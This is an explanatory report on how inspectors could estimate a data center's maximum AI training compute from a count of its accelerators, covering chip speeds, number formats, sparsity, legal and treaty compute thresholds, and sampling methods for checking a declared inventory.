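# Estimating a facility's maximum training compute from an on-site accelerator inventory

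## What an accelerator inventory is meant to show

An accelerator inventory is a count of the AI chips in a data center, sorted by type. Companies train large AI models on thousands of these chips working together, and chipmakers publish how fast each type can calculate. Anyone with the inventory can therefore work out an upper limit on the training the data center could complete in a given number of weeks. Researchers studying how governments might enforce rules on AI development have proposed inspections based on this calculation and partly patterned on nuclear and missile inspections.

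The hardest case involves two states that distrust each other. One suspects that a facility in the other has carried out, or is preparing, a training run larger than an agreement permits. The host state allows a short visit in which inspectors may enter certain rooms, count equipment and read labels, but may not see code, training data or models. The host has a motive for withholding these. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a tradeoff in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure.

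Inspectors may be able to establish a facility's computing capacity from its hardware, but not what the hardware is for. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compare AI chips with sarin, a nerve agent. Sarin has no civilian use, so a chemical weapons inspector can infer its purpose from its presence alone. The same cluster of AI chips, however, can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

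### The hardware, the units and the formula

An accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. A server is a computer in its own metal case; a typical H100 server holds eight accelerators alongside ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers sit in racks, which are cabinets with shared power and cooling. A cluster is a group of servers on a network fast enough for them to work on one job together.

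A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and it is the unit for counting the computation that goes into a model. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a facility computes. The two are related as distance is to speed, and confusing them makes an estimate wrong. A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by repeatedly adjusting them based on data. The term covers both a model's first training and later adjustments to the finished model.

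The estimate itself is a multiplication:

**training compute = (n₁ × p₁ + n₂ × p₂ + …) × U × t**

Each n is the number of chips of one model and each p is that model's peak speed, the highest FLOP/s on its datasheet for a stated number format. U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that a training run turns into useful operations, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Since the factors multiply, a 10% error in utilisation or time produces a 10% error in the estimate. An error in the count of one chip model affects the estimate in proportion to that model's share of the hall's total peak speed.

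An operator might declare a hall of 1,250 servers with eight H100s each, or 10,000 chips, in a building with 20 megawatts (MW) of IT power, which is the power for computing equipment, excluding cooling and building losses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives an H100's speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and uses this as a standard unit, the H100-equivalent, for comparing different kinds of chips. At that speed, the hall performs 9.89 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days if every chip ran at full speed.

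Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 MW, so the building's power supply could run about twice as many chips as the operator listed. Either room for expansion or chips that the operator left off the list would explain the surplus.

### Could have trained, and did train

The figure of 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP is a theoretical maximum, with every chip running at peak speed for the whole period (U = 1). No operator achieves this, because chips wait for data and for one another, and some fail. The maximum is still useful because, if it is below a limit, the counted chips cannot have exceeded that limit in that period.

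The plausible maximum is the largest run that a competent operator could complete with the same chips in the same time. Estimating it requires a judgement about utilisation. Scher and colleagues use 50% in one of their calculations and call their assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 50% utilisation, the hall could perform about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. This is usually the better number for an inspector assessing whether a suspicion is credible, although, unlike the theoretical maximum, it depends on a utilisation figure that can be disputed.

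Neither number measures the compute the operator actually used. The count would be the same whether the 10,000 chips spent three months training a single model, training fifty small ones, running an existing model for users, running climate simulations or sitting idle. It also shows only what was in the hall on the day of the visit. An inspector who applies it to the past three months assumes the chips were there the whole time, and needs delivery records or earlier visits to support that assumption.

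Determining how a facility used its capacity requires evidence about what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a data center's operator keeps a register of its chips' activities, lets outsiders check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. (A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour.) The inventory supplies the total from which the verified use is subtracted. The example hall has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If its operator can prove that 15 million of them went to other work, the remaining 6.6 million would still allow about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed. Even a large amount of verified innocent use may therefore leave enough chip-hours for a very large run.

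### The thresholds

An estimate of this kind means something only beside a limit. Two laws now in force contain one.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A company may contest the presumption, but according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), it must show that the model poses no such risk, not just that the company has reduced it. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (Slaughter and May, 2025), the European Commission raised this threshold from a proposed 10^22 after consultation, and it concedes that compute is an "imperfect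 proxy" for a model's capabilities.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that they did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

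California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. In both jurisdictions, exceeding the compute threshold brings duties such as documentation and reporting, but neither law forbids a training run because of its size.

Prohibitions appear only in proposals, none of which any state has adopted. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The ban would start at 10^23 for further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not exist. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found three others with numerical limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues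 would prohibit runs above 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues, and separately Aguirre, would require licenses for runs above 10^25 and prohibit them above 10^27.

The table sets these limits beside the time that the example hall would need to reach them.

| Training compute | Who sets it, and what follows | Hall at peak speed | Hall at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | 17 minutes | 34 minutes |
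| 10^23 FLOP | EU: one test for a general-purpose model. Scher and colleagues: ban on further training of older models | 2.8 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues: ban | 28 hours | 2.3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU: presumption of systemic risk. Al Ramiah: ban. Miotti, Aguirre: licence | 12 days | 23 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | California: duties on frontier developers | 117 days | 234 days |
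| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti, Aguirre: ban | 3.2 years | 6.4 years |

How exact an inventory must be depends heavily on the row. A miscount of a thousand chips would not change the answer for a ban at 10^24, which the operator could break over a weekend, or for a ban at 10^27, which would still be out of reach in any ordinary run. The estimate needs care around 10^25 and 10^26, where the answer depends on whether the run lasted three weeks or three months and on how well the operator used the chips.

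Some proposals limit speed or cluster size instead of total compute, and a chip count can be compared directly with those limits. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They chose this threshold to fit their compute limits. By their calculation, which assumes 50% utilisation and a faster 8-bit number format, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a group too small for monitoring could not practically complete a forbidden run. The example hall is 625 times the monitoring threshold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's table, Miotti and colleagues would prohibit speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s. If inspectors applied that limit to the hall's 16-bit speed, the declared chips would be about 1% below it, and 14 more servers would put the hall above it.

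The limits may also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for a given level of capability has dropped about threefold each year. If that continued, developers could match a 10^25 FLOP model with little more than 10^24 FLOP after two years, and an agreement meant to hold capability steady would have to cover smaller and smaller data halls.

However, legal thresholds apply to individual models, and a developer may train one model in several buildings. Finding that one building's maximum is below the limit therefore does not show that the operator is below it, and the operator may also have chips that the inspectors never saw. The building's total also includes computation that the law does not count. The European Commission (2025), in its guidance to developers, asks them to include the computation used to generate private training data,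 even data they discard, but lets them exclude safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models. An inspector cannot make these deductions from a chip count. The Commission accepts a developer's own estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. Developers have full records of their runs, so an outsider with only a list of hardware should not expect to produce a more accurate estimate.

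### From Shavit's proposal to the current drafts

The idea of checking training limits by inspecting chips goes back largely to Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model). He modeled the idea on nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors verify that states use enrichment equipment for energy and not for weapons. He proposed that software built into each chip should occasionally save a trace of the model in the chip's memory, that developers should keep records that could explain those traces, and that governments should track chips from the factory so that nobody could build a secret stock. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips, compare each serial number with the declared one to confirm that the owner still had the chip, and read its log.

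Shavit assumed that an operator could use every chip at full speed, the theoretical maximum above, so that inspectors would not underestimate what a cheating operator could train. On that basis, he converted known training runs into chip time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,640 days on one H100; the example hall could do the same work in under nine hours. He also estimated that about 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021, could catch a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in a world with ten million chips. That estimate depends on the logging software. Without it, inspectors can confirm that a chip exists and who holds it, but not what it did.

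Later work still relied on counting chips but depended less on new technology. Scher and Thiergart note that states could immediately begin sending inspectors to visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave, provided the host lets them in. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied verification rules in 33 arms-control treaties, would rely mainly on remote monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud services. They would send inspectors to the largest sites routinely and to other sites when something looked wrong or a member state asked.

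The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most specific about what belongs on the list. Each state would register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the 16-chip limit, along with the connections between them, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which removes the easiest excuse for a discrepancy. In the formula, quantity gives n, type gives p, and the connections affect how high U can go. Serial numbers help prevent counting a chip twice. The interval between updates gives t, and 90 days is long for a hall of this size because, at 50% utilisation, its declared chips could complete three consecutive runs of 10^25 FLOP before the next update was due.

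## How fast each chip model is

The formula needs a peak speed for each chip model. An inspector can look this up on the maker's datasheet, but the datasheet lists many speeds for the same chip. For the H100, Nvidia (2023) lists speeds from 34 trillion to 3,958 trillion FLOP/s. To choose the right one, an inspector has to know how many bits the chip uses for each number, whether the maker has doubled the figure to allow for sparsity, and how many chips the figure covers.

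### Number formats

Storing each number in fewer bits makes it less precise but lets a chip process more numbers per second. Over time, AI developers have learned to work with less precise numbers, and chipmakers have designed their chips to suit. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. For example, the H100 without sparsity performs 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

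The example hall's speed of 9.89 × 10^18 FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the same 10,000 chips perform 1.98 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and their theoretical maximum over 90 days rises from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The hall then exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and its speed goes from just under the limit that Miotti and colleagues proposed to almost twice that limit. A limit on speed therefore has to name a number format, because otherwise two governments can count the same hall correctly and still disagree about whether it complies.

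For large training runs today, 8-bit is the better assumption. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database measures every site in 8-bit operations because Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. This is Epoch AI's understanding rather than the result of a survey of published runs, so an inspector should also calculate the 16-bit figure. If a developer does part of the work in 16-bit, the result will fall between the two figures.

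Training with 4-bit numbers is less established. Nvidia lists a 4-bit training speed of 35,000 trillion FLOP/s for Rubin, its newest chip, which is twice the chip's 8-bit speed. It also projects that Rubin will train a ten-trillion-parameter model with a quarter of the chips that the previous generation needs. These specifications and projections come from the seller, and they don't show that anyone has completed a large training run in 4-bit. By November 2026, Epoch AI counted 4-bit among the common formats for AI, but in its data center estimates it associates 4-bit with running finished models. An inspector who finds Rubin chips still has reason to calculate the theoretical maximum in 4-bit too, because that maximum should be hard to exceed. The example hall doesn't need a separate 4-bit calculation, because the H100 is no faster in 4-bit than in 8-bit. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72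 for AI Training and Inference*, a vendor's comparison, lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 in both formats.

The doubling rule also fails for Rubin, which performs 4,000 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit and 17,500 trillion in 8-bit. An inspector who doubled the 16-bit speed would get 8,000 trillion, less than half the true 8-bit speed.

Even "8-bit" is ambiguous, because datasheets list separate speeds for 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) and 8-bit whole numbers (INT8). The two speeds are equal on the H100, but for Rubin, Nvidia lists only 250 trillion INT8 operations per second, one-seventieth of the FP8 speed. Anyone who used the INT8 figure would conclude that a Rubin is slower than an H20, the weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China.

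### Sparsity

With sparsity, a chip can skip multiplications by zero and finish in half the time if two of every four numbers in a block are zero. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, which doubles the printed speed. For the H100 in 8-bit, Nvidia prints 3,958 trillion FLOP/s and adds in a footnote that the speed without sparsity is half as high. Engineers call the lower figure the dense speed. It is the one to use because, as far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier runs don't use sparsity.

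The same digits appear more than once on the H100 datasheet, so it is easy to halve the wrong line. The figure 1,979 trillion is both the sparse 16-bit speed and the dense 8-bit speed, and 989 trillion is both the dense 16-bit speed and the sparse speed in TF32, a more precise format. In a comparison of the H20 with the H100, Tom's Hardware listed the H100's dense 16-bit speed as 495 trillion, half of Nvidia's figure. That is the dense TF32 speed, so somebody probably halved a figure that was already dense.

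Comparing one chip's sparse speed with another's dense speed gives a misleading ratio. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put the H200 at 13 times the speed of the H20 by comparing the H200's sparse speed of 3,958 trillion FLOP/s with the H20's dense speed of 296 trillion. The ratio of their dense speeds is 6.7.

Nvidia has changed its practice, so halving all its figures doesn't work either. Its page for eight-chip servers lists 8-bit speeds of 72,000 trillion FLOP/s for eight B200s, from the Blackwell generation before Rubin, and 140,000 trillion for eight Rubins. The B200 figure is sparse but the Rubin figure is dense, so Rubin looks about twice as fast as the B200 when it is nearly four times as fast. An inspector who halved both figures would credit the Rubins with half their real speed.

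However, Nvidia quotes Rubin's sparse speed for running models in 4-bit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported it as five times that of the Blackwell-based GB200, but that ratio is correct only if the GB200's speed is dense. The ratio between their sparse speeds is 2.5. Sparsity also doesn't always double a chip's speed. On the B300, an upgraded B200, it raises the 4-bit speed by only a third.

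### Chips, superchips and racks

Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in larger units. A GB200 "superchip" combines two B200 chips with one CPU, and an NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 B200s. Nvidia's specifications for these products list speeds for the rack and the superchip but not for a single B200, so an inspector has to divide the rack's speed by 72 or the superchip's by two.

Reports of chip numbers are often just as unclear. Epoch AI gives the example of an industry source that mentions "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips". The phrase could mean 50,000 B200s, 100,000 B200s if the source counts superchips, or 3.6 million if it counts racks. In Epoch AI's experience, such sources usually mean 50,000 B200s, but it cross-checks each case. An inspector reading a declared inventory should ask the operator to state the unit.

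Counting dies instead of chips can cause a further doubling, because each Blackwell chip consists of two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced six million Blackwell GPUs (Nvidia's word for its AI chips) when the company had shipped three million packages, because he was counting dies. Nvidia has also named its racks inconsistently. Lockwood records in technical notes on Rubin that the company announced in 2025 that it would name racks after the number of dies, which would make a Rubin rack with 72 chips an "NVL144". In 2026 it went back to "NVL72".

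The datasheet speeds for an older product, the H100 NVL, can mislead in the same way. The 2023 datasheet lists 7,916 trillion FLOP/s, but that is the sparse 8-bit speed of two linked cards. In another edition, Nvidia gives 3,341 trillion for one card, well below half the 2023 figure. The listed speed can therefore depend on the edition of the datasheet as well as the line.

Mistakes about number format, sparsity and unit multiply. For a single B200 in a GB200 rack whose operator trains in 16-bit, the correct speed is 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, which SemiAnalysis also lists. Reading the 8-bit line instead gives 5,000 trillion, using the sparse figure doubles that to 10,000 trillion, and using the superchip column doubles it again to 20,000 trillion, eight times the correct speed.

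In a hall of 100 such racks, an inspector who made all three mistakes would count 7,200 chips and calculate 1.44 × 10^20 FLOP/s instead of 1.8 × 10^19. The hall would then seem able to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 19 hours at peak speed, when it would need more than six days. If the operator trains in 8-bit, the 8-bit line is the correct one to use, and the overestimate is fourfold instead of eightfold. The mistake about units can also produce an underestimate, if an operator lists superchips and the inspector counts each as one chip.

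### H100-equivalents

To express a mixed set of chips in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI takes the dense 8-bit speed of all the chips together and divides it by the dense 8-bit speed of one H100:

**H100-equivalents = (number of chips × dense 8-bit speed of each) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s)**

The table applies this formula to the chips an inspector could find in late 2026. It lists each chip's dense speed in trillions of operations per second. Most of the Nvidia figures come from Nvidia's specifications, divided by the number of chips and halved for sparsity where necessary. The H200's figures come from DataCrunch, and the H20's come from Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*.

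The other figures are less direct. Those for Amazon's Trainium2 and Huawei's Ascend chips are Epoch AI's estimates. The TPU row is an average calculated from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which puts Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. The rows for AMD's MI308X and Nvidia's H800, both made for China, use conversions from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The ≈ sign marks a speed calculated from an H100-equivalent or from the chip's speed in another format.

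| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Chip power (watts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and its export version, the A800 | ≈312 | 624 | – | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM, the usual server version) | 989 | 1,979 | up to 700 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H100 (PCIe card) | 756 | 1,513 | 300–350 | 0.76 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 700 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H800 (export version) | ≈989 | ≈1,979 | – | 1.00 |
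| Nvidia H20 (export version) | 148 | 296 | 400 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia B200 or B300, eight-chip server | 2,250 | 4,500 | 1,000 (B200) | 2.27 |
| Nvidia B200 or B300, NVL72 rack | 2,500 | 5,000 | 1,200 (B200), 1,400 (B300) | 2.53 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 1,800–2,300 (unconfirmed) | 8.84 |
| Google TPU (average shipped, third quarter of 2026) | – | ≈4,900 | – | about 2.5 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | – | ≈1,300 | – | 0.66 |
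| AMD MI308X (export version) | – | ≈1,300 | – | 0.66 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280–400 | 560–800 | – | 0.28–0.40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780–800 | ≈1,500–1,600 | – | 0.76–0.81 |

The B200 power figures come from Sun's personal page of chip specifications, and the B300 figure comes from Lockwood. The Rubin range comes from AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, a weak source. The range is at least compatible with Nvidia's plan for a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubins, which allows 2,500 watts per chip for everything on the site.

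A model name sometimes isn't specific enough to determine a chip's speed. If the example hall's H100s were PCIe cards, the hall would be 24% slower than its declaration implies. A B200 is about 10% faster in a rack than in an eight-chip server. Telling such versions apart during an inspection is a separate problem. "TPU" covers several generations of chip, and Epoch AI's shipment figures imply that the average TPU became about a fifth faster between the second and third quarters of 2026.

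The speeds of Huawei's chips are uncertain even when the model is known. Most sources give 320 trillion FLOP/s for the 910B in 16-bit, but Epoch AI found specifications from 280 to 400 trillion for its subvariants. No 8-bit speed has been published for the 910C. Epoch AI assumes it is about double the 16-bit speed, but that ratio does not hold for Rubin.

### Converting a mixed fleet

Suppose a hall contains 4,000 H100s, 2,000 H20s, ten GB200 NVL72 racks and 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The H100s count as 4,000 H100-equivalents and the H20s as about 300. The racks hold 720 B200s, which count as about 1,820. The Ascends add roughly 780. The total is 6,900 H100-equivalents from 7,720 chips, or about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 8-bit.

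The conversion also shows that an inspector's care matters most when counting the fastest chips. The H20s are a quarter of this fleet's chips but only 4% of its speed, while the B200s are 9% of the chips and 26% of the speed. Overlooking one NVL72 rack would lower the estimate as much as overlooking 1,200 H20s, which would fill 150 eight-chip servers.

Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent by the H100's 16-bit speed instead of its 8-bit speed. Both definitions give the same result for Hopper (the generation that includes the H100) and Blackwell, because chips in both generations run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A Rubin, however, counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents in 8-bit and only 4.0 in 16-bit. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, which two Rubins would exceed under Epoch AI's formula, but it would take four to exceed it under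 the treaty's own definition.

The example hall's 10,000 H100s have the same 8-bit speed as about 1,130 Rubins, which would fit in 16 racks. Matching their 16-bit speed would take about 2,470 Rubins, or 35 racks. Any agreement that uses H100-equivalents therefore needs to specify the number format. If it specifies 16-bit, it will understate the speed of Rubins that train in 8-bit by more than half.

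### What H100-equivalents leave out

An H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed. An H100 and an H200 each count as one, and both contain the same computing die, according to IFP, a US think tank. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100. A model too large for one chip's memory has to be split across several chips, which then spend part of their time exchanging data. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore misses the H200's advantage in training very large models.

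Memory matters even more for running finished models. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but it reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, against the H100's 3.35. ChinaTalk calls it arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models to users. Before the H20 reached the market, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* claimed that one of the chips made for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running models. Epoch AI now has a separate index for running models, which includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Arithmetic speed is still the better guide for an inspector concerned with training, and a hall full of H20s is much less of a concern than its usefulness for serving models might suggest.

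Slower links between chips can lengthen training. Nvidia gave the H800 roughly the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links, so that it could export the chip under the American rules of the time. A hall of 10,000 H800s therefore counts as 10,000 H100-equivalents. But chips in a large run constantly exchange results, and with slower links they wait longer. The H800 hall would finish the same run later than a hall of 10,000 H100s, or at best at the same time, if its engineers could arrange the work so that the links were never the bottleneck.

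The number of chips matters for a similar reason. An operator would need about 67,000 H20s to match the example hall's 10,000 H100s. The H20s alone would draw almost 27 MW at full power, more than the building's 20 MW of IT power, and would be much harder to keep synchronized. When two fleets have the same total speed, the one with fewer, faster and better-connected chips can usually complete the larger run.

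Software differences are the hardest to quantify. According to ChinaTalk, how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice is an open question, and it is much less certain whether Chinese chips reach their promised speeds than how many exist. Adding Nvidia and Huawei chips into one total also assumes that they could share a training run, although they depend on different software. An inspector who assumes every Ascend runs at its full datasheet speed is therefore unlikely to underestimate what the facility could train, but may overestimate it considerably.

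## Counting chips in the time an inspection allows

Once inspectors know how fast each chip model is, they need to know how many of each the hall contains. They can count rooms, racks, servers or individual chips. Counting the larger units is quicker, but the inspectors then have to assume what is inside them.

### Rooms, racks, servers and chips

Suppose the floor plan of the example hall shows four servers to a rack, so that its 1,250 servers fill 313 racks. An inspector who counts only rooms has to take the number of racks from the plan. Counting the racks removes that reliance on the plan, but the inspector still has to assume that each rack holds four servers. If a fifth of the racks hold three, the hall has 63 fewer servers than the inspector thinks, an error of 5%.

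Counting servers removes this error but gives the right chip count only if every server holds its full eight H100s. Inspectors can't see how many chips a closed server contains, and if every server held seven, the hall would have 8,750 chips instead of 10,000. To count the chips themselves, inspectors have to open each server or read the chips' serial numbers through its software, which the operator controls.

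Inspectors can do part of the work before they arrive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes inspections that would check whether exported chips are still where the buyer said they would be. The operator would send an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map, and its shipping and receiving logs in advance. On site, the inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and review the operator's equipment database. The database is the weaker check because the operator may have produced the declared inventory from it, in which case the two would match even if both were wrong.

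### What a count costs

The time needed for a count depends mostly on how long it takes to open a server. The table below assumes that inspectors work in pairs, one reading and one recording, for eight hours a day. A pair needs one minute to count a rack, two minutes to read the label on a server, and 45 minutes to have a server shut down, open it, compare its eight chips with the list and close it again. These times are illustrative guesses. If opening a server took 90 minutes, the figures in the last three rows would double.

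| Method | Inspector-hours | Time for ten inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 313 racks | 10 | 1 hour |
| Read the label on all 1,250 servers | 83 | 1 day |
| Open 57 servers | 86 | 1 day |
| Open 256 servers | 384 | 5 days |
| Open all 1,250 servers | 1,875 | 23 days |

Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could monitor the world's chips, assuming each can check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. At that rate, checking every chip in the example hall would take ten inspector-years, roughly ten times the figure in the table. However, his inspectors would also read each chip's activity log and look for signs of tampering.

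Nuclear inspections give some idea of how much inspection time states have accepted. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publication according to which checking the full inventory of a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days. That would be enough time to open 256 servers, but not all 1,250.

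The operator also loses computing time. Baker assumes, conservatively, that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. If opening a server causes one such interruption, the operator loses 5,700 chip-days to a sample of 57 servers, or just over half a day of the whole hall's work. Opening every server would use up twelve and a half days of that work. Nuclear operators accept interruptions too, since their plants tend to shut down for an inventory.

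### Sampling against a declared inventory

Sampling lets inspectors test the operator's declared inventory without opening every server. They open a random sample of the declared servers and compare the contents with the declaration. A server counts as false if it doesn't match, whether it is empty, partly filled, broken or filled with a different chip.

If N servers are on the list, D of them are false and the inspectors open n, the chance of finding at least one false server is:

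**P = 1 − [(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]**

Each fraction is the chance that the next server is genuine, given that all the earlier ones were. The numerator and denominator both fall by one each time because the inspectors don't open the same server twice (sampling without replacement).

If 5% of the example hall's servers are false, D is 63. The chance that the first server opened is genuine is 1,187/1,250. If it is, the chance that the second is also genuine is 1,186/1,249, and so on. The product of these chances for 57 servers is just under 0.05, so inspectors who open 57 have a 95% chance of finding at least one false server. If only 1% are false (13 servers), they have to open about 256 for the same chance.

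Baker uses a simpler formula, log(1 − P) / log(1 − D/N), which gives the sample size directly. It assumes that inspectors might draw the same item twice, so it slightly overstates the sample needed, giving 58 servers instead of 57 and 287 instead of 256.

Detecting the same percentage discrepancy in a larger hall requires only a slightly larger sample. In a hall with 12,500 servers, opening 59 would give a 95% chance of detecting a 5% discrepancy. But 5% of that hall's chips is 5,000, compared with 500 in a hall a tenth the size. To detect a fixed number of missing chips, inspectors have to enlarge the sample roughly in proportion to the hall.

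The formula holds only if every server is equally likely to be chosen. The inspectors therefore have to choose the servers themselves, after the operator has submitted the list, and go to them straight away. They also can't save time by opening whole racks, because false servers may be grouped together. If the false servers fill 16 complete racks, inspectors who open all 60 servers in 15 randomly chosen racks have only a 55% chance of finding a false one. If they instead open 57 servers chosen at random from across the hall, the chance is about 95%.

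### What a clean sample leaves open

If all 57 sampled servers match the list, some of the other 1,193 may still be false. A sample of that size would miss a single false server more than 95% of the time. But if 63 or more servers were false, the chance of a clean sample would be less than 5%, so the inspectors can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 63 are false.

Those 63 servers should contain 504 H100s, with a combined 16-bit speed of 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If they are all empty, the hall's speed could be as low as 9.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s instead of the declared 9.89 × 10^18. Finding no false servers in a sample of 256 reduces the possible shortfall to about 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

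If inspectors find even one false server among the 57 they open, the estimate for the whole hall is about 22, and the upper limit rises to about 100, or 8%. They then have good reason to open more servers.

The agreement determines how small the limit needs to be. The table shows how many servers inspectors must open for a 95% chance of detecting various discrepancies. The last column gives the largest training run the missing chips could complete elsewhere in 90 days, at 50% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

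| False servers | Servers to open | Declared speed of the false servers (FLOP/s) | Run possible with their chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325 (26%) | 10 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 63 (5%) | 57 | 5.0 × 10^17 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| 33 (2.6%) | 107 | 2.6 × 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 13 (1%) | 256 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| 3 (0.2%) | 789 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 9.2 × 10^22 |

Under a ban on runs above 10^25 FLOP, inspectors can detect that the chips for such a run are missing by opening ten servers. If the ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, they have to open 107. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and 504 unverified chips fall below that scale. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Three missing servers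 would exceed that limit. To have a 95% chance of detecting their absence, inspectors would have to open 789 servers, which saves only about a third of the work of a full count.

An operator with several halls, or several operators working together, could also contribute a few chips from each hall to one run. Shavit proposes sampling all the halls as a single stock. If ten halls like the example were each missing 33 servers, the missing chips together could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. Opening ten servers in one hall would give a 24% chance of finding a false one, while opening ten in every hall would give a 93% chance.

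### Errors in both directions

So far the false servers have been empty, so the declared inventory is too high. Empty or non-working servers lower the estimate for the hall, but they shouldn't automatically lower the estimate for the operator. The missing chips may be awaiting repair or running somewhere else. Until the operator accounts for them, an inspector estimating the operator's total capacity should keep counting them.

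The upper limit of 63 servers is less reassuring when servers contain faster chips than declared, because those raise the estimate. If the 63 servers held eight B200s each instead of eight H100s, the hall would be 6% faster than declared. With eight Rubins each, it would be 15% faster in 16-bit and 40% faster in 8-bit. The sample limits the number of false servers, but to convert that into a limit on speed, inspectors have to assume that those servers contain the fastest chip they might hold.

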